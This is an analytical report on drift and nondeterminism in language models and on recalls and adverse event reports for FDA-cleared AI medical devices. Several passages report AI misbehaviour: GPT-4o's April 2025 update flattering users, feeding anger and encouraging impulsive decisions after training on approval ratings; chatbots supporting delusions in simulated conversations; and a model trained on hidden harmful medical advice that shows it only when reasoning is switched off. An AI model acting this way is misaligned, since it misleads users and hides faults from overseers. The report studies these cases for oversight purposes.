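Consistency on financial tasks varies a lot between models. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on company filings and an artificial financial database. According to Nicholson, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs in every run at temperature 0, while a model with 120 billion did so in only about 12.5 per cent of runs. Despite the paper's title, these figures measure variation between repeated runs, not change over time. One large model is weak evidence that size causes inconsistency, and Nicholson's own 8-billion-parameter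 model was not fully consistent.

Variation matters more when it affects whether an answer is right. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites two earlier studies that measured whether accuracy changes when a prompt is repeated. Atıl and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs at temperature zero. Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53 per cent of the prompts, the accuracy of the answer changed when the prompt was repeated in a new chat.

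### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

In theory, a temperature of 0 removes the randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, traces most of the remaining variation to the way servers group requests:

1. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
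2. To score the possible next tokens, the model adds up long lists of numbers many times over.
3. The server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. To keep the chip busy, its software splits the sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition.
4. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.
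5. Usually the leading token wins anyway. But if two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can put the other one in front, and the rest of the text follows from it.

Thinking Machines ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. Many engineers had attributed varying answers to the chip, because its many cores may finish their work in an unpredictable order. The chip produces the same results when it processes the same batch of requests, but a customer can't control which other requests are in the batch.

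The company then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This first difference was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. After 1,000 tokens there were 80 distinct answers, and the most common had appeared only 78 times. The number of distinct answers was only 8 per cent of the number of runs, but at least 92 per cent of pairs of answers differed somewhere.

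Thinking Machines fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the normal software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the normal software. Thinking Machines had put little work into speed, so the gap could well narrow.

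A second serving program, SGLang, gained a similar mode later that month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests with 50 trials each. In normal mode, a single prompt produced three or four distinct outputs, and one test that mixed prompts with a shared opening passage produced up to 18. In the repeatable mode, every test produced only one distinct output.

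So some nondeterminism is an engineering choice, and a bank that runs an open model on its own computers can pay to remove it. This would also make updates much easier to detect, because if a server always gives the same answer to the same request, a single changed answer proves that something has changed. A bank that buys access to a provider's model has to accept the provider's choice.

Even with the fix, Thinking Machines notes that different chips or software versions may still give different results. Batch size also doesn't explain all the variation, since Nicholson's local model still gave slightly different answers when it ran one request at a time with fixed random numbers. A possible cause is the way the software divides up a single request, which can also change the order of addition, but Nicholson did not look for the cause.

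### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of versions is now mainly of historical interest, but its design and the argument over it are still useful. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks at a temperature of 0.1. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
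|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Opinion survey | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming | Ran without editing | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Programming, extra text removed | Passed the tests | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The original test used only prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported its result as a fall from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. AI as Normal Technology's newsletter article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version could really do the task, so the fall did not show that GPT-4 had become worse at it. Chen and colleagues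 then added composite numbers to their test, which produced the figures in the table.

The critics concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of ability. The programming results fit this reading, since the June version wrote better code but wrapped it in extra formatting that stopped it from running. A company that fed the code straight into its own software would still have had a failure, so the distinction is of limited use for change control.

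On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. As many as eight answers in 100 may have gone from right to wrong while four went from wrong to right. A bank that compared only overall accuracy would miss most of these changes.

On the opinion survey of 1,506 questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. The two runs differed on 2.8 per cent of questions for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, so randomness can account for at most roughly a quarter of the change. The paper reports no such figures for GPT-4 or for the other tasks, so it is unclear how many of the changed medical answers were due to randomness.

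Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that every claim of drift needs a check like this, which Kaplan calls a null test. The researcher compares two samples from the same model, and the difference should be no larger than the noise. Kaplan considers the 2.8 and 7.0 per cent figures the closest published counterpart to this test, and notes that none of the studies of deployed models reports the smallest change it could detect.

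However, the 2023 study is not evidence of silent updates, because the two versions had separate dated names and OpenAI offered both at the time. Customers could stay with the March version until OpenAI retired it.

### One moving name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change under a single name. They tested whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Graders scored each reply negatively for flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for a delusion, and positively for disagreement, calming language, a change of subject and suggestions to seek help.

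In mid-August 2025, SpiralBench, a public benchmark, recorded about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive from gpt-5-chat-latest on 14 opening messages. A second test in early October used the same model name and openings, and positive behaviour outweighed negative. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. Human graders also scored the October set, at 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative.

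A different test procedure or a stricter grader could produce such a reversal. But the name for the older GPT-4o model scored about the same on both dates in the same comparison, so both explanations are unlikely. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Fourteen conversations are few, and nobody repeated the August run to measure its noise, but a swing from ten to one against to more than two to one in favour is very large.

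OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a real change to a model. On 3 October, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The share of acceptable answers on OpenAI's own mental health test rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its models handled badly, so the scores exaggerate the effect on ordinary conversations.

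The name gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to whichever model ChatGPT was using, so the update very probably explains the reversal. However, Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to early October, so some may have run before the 3rd. The update was silent in that the name stayed the same, but OpenAI announced it and meant it as an improvement. The model became slightly worse in some other areas. On a test of factual questions, 52 per cent of the answers it attempted were wrong, up from 49 per cent. A bank that cares more about correct answers about fees than about emotional support might have preferred the August version.

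Kirgis and colleagues studied a model name that OpenAI designed to point to different versions over time. Their result doesn't cover names that are supposed to stay on one version, so their conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can differ the next day is too strong.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar sudden change in a different task. Over 18 months, researchers repeatedly asked OpenAI's models to predict the band gap of materials, a property that affects how they conduct electricity. One model's typical error shifted by nearly half an electronvolt in one day. The paper traces this to a change on 20 November 2024 in the model OpenAI provided under the same name. It calls the update undocumented but cites OpenAI for it, so customers who followed OpenAI's notices might have known.

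### One dated name, opposite results

A dated name refers to one fixed version, but it may not fully protect a bank from such surprises. Żatuchin (2026) points out in *The Dice Roll Method* that a provider can change the batching, numerical precision, safety filters or routing of requests while the version stays the same.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have detected a change of this kind. The experiment used GPT-4o as a judge, under the dated name gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An agent picked one of 11 strategies for answering, such as working step by step, and GPT-4o decided whether the answer beat a standard one. The agent became more likely to pick strategies that won and less likely to pick those that lost. Liu then measured how far the agent's preferences from text tasks carried over to image tasks. A score near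 0 means hardly at all, and a score above 0.5 means substantially.

In May 2026, eight runs gave an average of 1.18, with scores from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs of the same experiment all gave exactly 0. Liu calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The difference between the two batches is statistically overwhelming, but that doesn't reveal its cause, and three facts point elsewhere:

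- Liu reached GPT-4o through api2d, an intermediary. The same name in the request does not prove that the intermediary passed it to the same model.
- The exact zeros are suspicious. The agent chose strategies at random and another model wrote the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so results should scatter a little even if the effect had disappeared. Exact zeros would follow if the strategy weights never moved, for instance because the judge's verdicts did not reach the program. In another part of the study, Liu excluded a GPT-4o result of zero on two measures as a data artifact.
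- The effect came back. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment under the same dated name through a different intermediary, and five runs averaged 1.25. A variant that had also given eight zeros earlier in June now averaged 1.01.

Liu treats the recovery as confirmation that the zeros came from a temporary version. That would require OpenAI to have changed a dated model and then changed it back within weeks. A fault or a substitution at the first intermediary is at least as likely. A test through OpenAI's own service on the same days would have distinguished between these explanations. Liu also calls the later rerun an official replication in one place and says in another that nobody had attempted one.

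For these reasons, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI alters dated models, but better evidence that a deployer needs to know who handles its requests. If an intermediary swapped the model or lost the verdicts, that would have changed the bank's assistant as much as an update by the provider.

### Thirty days of chatbot judgments

Vasilyev collected the most detailed record of day-to-day change. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations (Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5) rated 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day, producing 16,500 judgments. They scored the actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. The second run immediately followed the first, which gave a measure of noise for each day. Vasilyev compared days up to 25 days apart because longer gaps left too few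 pairs.

| Answers compared | Average difference in the score of an action |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62, but about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88, but 0.38 between the two Opus settings |

On this evidence, waiting nearly a month usually changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot. Even the growth from about 0.27 to 0.46 overstates the drift, because the two runs on the same day listed the items in the same order, but the order changed each day. Answers one day apart already differed by 0.08 to 0.20 more than answers from the same day. Vasilyev attributes most of that jump to the order, though the design can't fully separate the effect of order from the effect of time. Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14, except for Mistral.

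Within this fairly calm picture, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services. The causes are progressively less certain.

The clearest case is Mistral's. On 27 September the company moved the account to a new version of its product. Its release notes described the migration, but the main sign of it in the interface was a renamed option. After the move, comments on the presidential actions became almost three times as long, the average size of a score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Confidence was lower on every day after the move than on any day before it.

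Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its knowledge, but on six days it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16 per cent longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. For one day in the middle of this period it gave January again, and its answers also returned to normal that day. Vasilyev infers that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but the date and the style are unlikely to have changed on the same days by chance. The newly released Sonnet 5.5 was not the cause, since it gave June. The study doesn't show whether the weights, the instructions or some other part of the service changed.

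In the third change, both settings of Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. The share of actions that scored zero rose from 0.3 to 8.0 per cent at one setting and from 2.5 to 14.3 per cent at the other. This ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5 didn't change in that period, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

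Vasilyev picked those five days after seeing the data, which makes almost any pattern look stronger. Vasilyev therefore also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. But the test treats days as interchangeable, so it will overstate significance if neighbouring days tend to resemble each other. The chatbots could also search the web, and the study ran during an election campaign, so news could have affected their answers. News is unlikely to explain a shift that reversed overnight, but Vasilyev could not inspect what the services retrieved.

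An earlier study found a similar mix of explained and unexplained changes. Vasilyev reports that Cen and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and saw both gradual drift and sudden changes in the responses. Only some of the sudden changes coincided with known updates.

All five of Vasilyev's configurations were consumer chat services, where the provider controls the instructions, tools and routing as well as the model. A bank that calls a dated model directly has fewer components that could change. The public experiments offer much less evidence about that setup, since Liu's disputed case is the only one here involving a claimed change to a model under a dated name.

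### From changed answers to harm in use

Two answers can differ without causing harm. Nobody is harmed when a chatbot writes "New York City" where it used to write "Queens", or moves a president's score by half a point. But a few extra formatting marks around correct code can stop a company's software from working. The damage depends on how many customers ask the affected question, whether the new answer is worse, whether anyone catches it, and what the customer does next. Of these, repeated prompts can measure whether the new answer is worse, but only if somebody knows the right answer.

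Simulated users widen the gap between these tests and real use. Kirgis and colleagues told Kimi K2, which played the user, to let itself be led into delusional thinking, so their scores do not estimate how often this happens to real people. In one conversation the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, and kept typing throughout. The chats lasted only 20 turns and began with no memory of earlier ones, while some real users talk to a chatbot for hours over many days.

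Results can also depend on how the model is accessed. When the same researchers tested GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website, it scored 7.40 for negative behaviour, compared with 12.70 when software called it directly. It also suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website. Testing only through direct calls would have overstated the danger to ChatGPT's users. For GPT-5, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

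Laboratory prompts can also miss a change that matters. Kaplan deliberately trained a small reasoning model on subtly harmful medical advice. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the model's answers to the test questions looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the same weights gave clearly worse answers. Companies do shorten or disable this reasoning to save money. A bank that tested only the default setting would find no change, and its customers might be the first to notice one. Complaint files and incident reports would then record what happened to them, and no set of test prompts can replace those records.

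## Recalls and adverse event reports for medical AI

Medical devices have the longest public record of what happens to AI products after traditional approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first two AI devices in 1995, both for cervical cancer screening. By early 2026 its list of devices that use AI had 1,357 entries, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. A device failure may appear in a public database of recalls, in a database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, or in neither.

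### How a recall and a report come about

Manufacturers usually start recalls themselves, by correcting a faulty device or taking it off the market. The company must tell the FDA if it acted to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a breach of the law that may present one. A correction can be a software fix or a new label, so many recalled devices stay in the hospital. The FDA then reviews the company's plan and grades the hazard from Class I, where serious harm or death is reasonably likely, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. The FDA can order a recall but has rarely needed to.

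The other database is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports each year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

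The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using its adverse event reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the reports don't show how often people use each device. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system would replace MAUDE in May. The agency promised faster publication and easier searching, but no change in which events companies have to report.

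### Early recalls and missing clinical studies

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), some many times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the figure that Lee and colleagues cite for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through this route, which does not require prospective testing on patients.

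The 43 per cent figure is the share of recalls that came early, though the Reuters investigation treats it as a recall rate twice that of other devices. Only 3.4 per cent of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. Many of the devices were also new. If the FDA cleared a device in early 2024, any recall by November 2024 had to be an early one. A group of newer devices will therefore show a high share of early recalls even if it is no worse than an older group.

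Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for specialty, clearance period and type of company. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. It seems at least as likely that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

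Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. They combined recalls with MAUDE reports and with safety notices from manufacturers in 18 European countries. They counted 43 recalled devices, half of which were recalled within about 15 months. Lee and colleagues counted 60, a large difference for two such similar lists, probably because the two studies matched devices to recalls differently.

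| Type of device | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Standalone software | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one, but hardware made an even bigger difference. Ren and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7 per cent with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2 to 12.7 per cent and 1.6 to 16.8 per cent, overlap almost completely.

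The paper's main conclusion is that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a higher recall risk at any given time, 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Ren and colleagues counted the result as a finding because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

Their model could also understate the effect of poor testing on recalls. By design, it shrinks weak effects towards zero, and it holds constant the problems that users reported after approval. If poor testing leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, holding them constant removes part of the effect.

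The two studies cover largely the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other. They make it fairly likely that devices approved on limited evidence are recalled more often, though the size of the effect is uncertain. This supports doing traditional validation properly, but doesn't show that validation fails when a manufacturer carries it out.

### What went wrong in the recalled devices

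Lee and colleagues sorted the 182 recalls by the cause that the manufacturer gave. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109, delays or loss of function for 44, physical hazards for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13. At most two fell into the remaining category, changes after the device went on sale, which suggests that frequent changes are not the main weakness of approved AI devices.

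*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) uses the cause labels in the FDA's data to compare 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices and with 9,639 recalls that involved software products or software faults.

| Cause of recall | AI devices | Software-related devices | Other 510(k) devices |
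|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Any kind of change | 7% | 5% | 5% |

The last row includes changes to software, manufacturing, suppliers and labels. It covers 11 of the AI recalls. At the rate for other devices, it would cover about eight. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only seven of the 11 recalls involved software. These numbers are too small to support the claim by Chen, Teng and colleagues that software changes contribute substantially to AI recalls.

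Many of the faults were ordinary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, and searched both databases for them in November 2024. Forty of the devices had 113 recalls in total, three-quarters of which involved software. Some devices failed to start promptly, flipped images, lost data or calculated the wrong dose. One could bring up a different patient's record when a doctor compared scans. Recalls unrelated to software included those for short battery life and for grease that left marks on head scans.

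Careful testing of a fixed version could have caught many of these faults, and most of them could occur in a device without AI. One example, low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, looks like a failure of the algorithm. None of the examples clearly involves a device that gave different answers to the same input.

Some failures of this kind could be missing from the cause labels. Chen, Teng and colleagues list several categories for change control but none for drift or for poor accuracy in one group of patients. A manufacturer that recalled a device for either reason would probably have to choose "software design" or "other". Nearly a quarter of the AI recalls also had no settled cause.

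Among recalls with a known cause, ordinary design faults are far more common than problems caused by changes, and random variation in outputs is rarely the cause. But recalls happen only when someone has noticed a failure.

### Failures that no single patient reveals

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 63 per cent of the reports. The paper also says that fewer than five devices produced more than 98 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which the four largest product types together account for 82 per cent, but the reports are certainly concentrated.

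A device with many adverse event reports is not necessarily more dangerous than one with few. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers with the most reports may be the most diligent about filing them. A remote heart-monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports also lack basic facts more often than reports on other devices do. None of the 943 included the location of the event. Of these reports, 73 per cent did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for devices in general, and 32 per cent had no date, compared with 22 per cent.

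Even complete reports can mislead readers about whether a device caused harm. In both cases listed as deaths in the database, the family or the company indicated that the device was not to blame. One manufacturer reported an injury after its heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then traced the error to a human analyst.

The main problem, which better forms would not solve, is that many failures of a predictive device are visible only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80 per cent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80 per cent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. No individual doctor has seen a malfunction, so there may be nothing to report.

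A gradual loss of accuracy is hidden in the same way. Suppose a scan reader misses 10 per cent of tumours when the FDA clears it and 15 per cent three years later, because hospitals have bought new scanners. At a hospital with 40 tumour patients a year, the expected number of misses would rise from four to six. Even at its original accuracy, the device would miss six or more in about one year in five, so the hospital could reasonably attribute the increase to chance. It would also learn of many misses only months later, when patients came back with symptoms.

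A device's overall accuracy can look good even when it performs poorly in one group. If it finds 90 per cent of tumours in most patients but only 70 per cent in a group that makes up a tenth of cases, it still finds 88 per cent overall. Each miss in the smaller group looks like an expected occasional error. Doctors may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody has to report this.

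A recall may not follow either, because the manufacturer has to find the problem and judge that it breaks the law or threatens health. The manufacturer might instead treat a loss of accuracy as routine and improve the algorithm in its next update. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

All of these failures can occur in an algorithm that never changes. The back-testing that banks use on credit models could reveal a loss of accuracy because it looks at groups of cases, whereas MAUDE collects events one at a time. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes to training data and conditions of use, and test whether similar patients get similar results. They acknowledge that the mix of patients can change without the manufacturer knowing.

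### Whether AI devices are safer or their failures go unseen

One argument for the existing system is the low rate of recalls and adverse event reports in Lin and colleagues' review. Manufacturers had recalled 5.8 per cent of the AI devices, and 5.2 per cent had at least one adverse event report. The 489 reports comprised 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Lin and colleagues say both rates are lower than those for non-AI devices on the 510(k) route, such as surgical and implantable devices.

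The recall rate for AI devices does look low compared with the rates in two studies of devices cleared through 510(k). Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that 10.7 per cent of 28,246 devices cleared between 2008 and 2017 had been recalled by the end of 2019. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 11.1 per cent among 48,376 plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. AI devices should also have fewer recalls because many are standalone software, with no physical parts that can crack or become contaminated. Almost three-quarters of the AI devices in Ren and colleagues' study were of this kind.

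However, the devices in Dhawan and colleagues' study had been on the market for a median of 9.6 years, and many AI devices are much newer. A fair comparison uses devices of the same age. Lee and colleagues' estimates allow for this, and Dubin and colleagues found that 12.6 per cent of all 510(k) devices had a recall within nine years. For radiology devices, they found 16.1 per cent over an average of about seven years. Spreading those recalls evenly over time gives a rough comparison:

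| Time since clearance | AI devices recalled | All 510(k) devices, estimated | Radiology devices, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 years | 6.5% | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| 5 years | 8.2% | 7.2% | 11.8% |

At the same age, AI devices no longer look safer than the average 510(k) device. But about three-quarters of them are for radiology, and they have lower recall rates than radiology devices at three and five years. If recalls of other devices also tend to come early, the estimates for those devices are too low and AI compares more favourably. However, radiology includes large scanners with many parts that can fail, so software ought to have lower recall rates. None of these studies compares AI devices with non-AI software that does similar work, which would be the most useful comparison.

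The evidence that the system misses failures is also incomplete. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. Some of these 22 may have had reports that were not matched to them. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes searching for such reports as highly burdensome, partly because the codes for device types do not identify AI. Even if half of the 22 had unmatched reports, about a quarter of the recalled devices had no public report of a problem.

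Under-reporting affects ordinary devices too, so it can make AI devices look safer than ordinary ones only if it is worse for AI. It plausibly is, because a broken screw is easier to notice than a slightly worse scan reading. But nobody has measured the difference, and the low totals don't show whether AI devices are safe or whether many of their failures go unnoticed.

The Reuters investigation describes how a manufacturer added AI to the TruDi Navigation System, a device already in use that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In about three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In roughly four years afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, about nine times as many per year, and at least ten people were injured.

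The reports do not show how many operations used the system before or after the update, so the rise alone does not establish that the update was bad. Growing sales and greater public attention could account for some of the rise. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. Investigators could at least compare the rates before and after the update if they had a count of operations and a record of the software version used in each.

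Reuters also counted 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that a program for prenatal scans labelled the wrong body parts, but the program's owner said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Another 16 concerned heart monitors that allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The manufacturer reviewed all 16 reports and concluded that its device had missed only one such event.

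The FDA needs expert staff to investigate such disputes, and it has lost some. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one specialist unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Their work included testing whether a device's performance got worse over time.

### Narrow devices and generative AI

Most of the devices in these studies run narrow algorithms that stay fixed until the manufacturer installs a new version. A typical one measures an organ or marks a suspicious area on a scan. Only two of the 691 devices in Lin and colleagues' review used generative AI. These studies therefore provide little direct evidence about products that answer in free text, or about models that change every few weeks. Changes may have caused few recalls because these devices changed slowly. Even under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can skip a new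 application only for specified changes that the FDA has approved in advance.

The blind spots probably carry over to generative AI. If a system that summarises medical notes omits an allergy slightly more often after an update, each omission will look like an isolated mistake, just as each missed tumour does. Free text makes the pattern harder to find, because someone has to read the notes to discover what is missing. Many doctors already use generative AI to transcribe notes, and patients use chatbots to diagnose themselves. If the law does not treat such a product as a medical device, its provider does not have to send the FDA a device report when it fails.

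## Faulty updates and outside reviews at AI developers

Most of what outsiders know about faulty updates to language models comes from the companies that released them. These companies choose which failures to explain and how much to tell, and they can't report faults that nobody noticed, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often updates go wrong. The cases are still useful because the companies describe their checks in some detail, including the ones that failed.

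### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. It flattered users far more than the previous version did, and it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

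The update combined several changes, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory and fresher data. In part of OpenAI's training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

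Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the combined model:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.
- A small number of ChatGPT users tried it and seemed to like it.

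None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because the test results were good, despite a few experts' vague unease. It has since called that the wrong decision.

A traditional change review might have led to the same mistake. OpenAI's user trial closely resembled the side-by-side test that SR 11-7 recommended, and the new version did well. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ratings. Bank validators are familiar with a similar problem, because a credit model nearly always looks good on the data its developers used to build it. A validator with that experience could have asked for evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

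A validator could also have found the gap more simply by going through OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and asking for the test behind each requirement. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but that requirement had no test. Traditional validation routinely checks a system against its own specification. Here, that check would probably have helped more than giving the uneasy testers a veto, because testers who can say only that a model feels off will struggle to justify blocking a release under any rules.

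OpenAI did not say how many people were affected. In its first post about the episode, preserved by Longterm Wiki, the company said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a four-day fault could reach a very large number of them.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if nobody can measure them exactly and the user trial looks good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an early trial with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice the difference. The October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI announced with its scores, fits the new promise.

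### Three serving faults at Anthropic

The sycophantic GPT-4o was a new model, and a bank could at least have asked its provider for a warning. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected models already in service. In August and September 2025, problems in the software and servers that run the models made some answers worse, while customers kept using the same model names.

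| Fault | Models affected | Began | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fixed from 4 September |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Software sometimes lost the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

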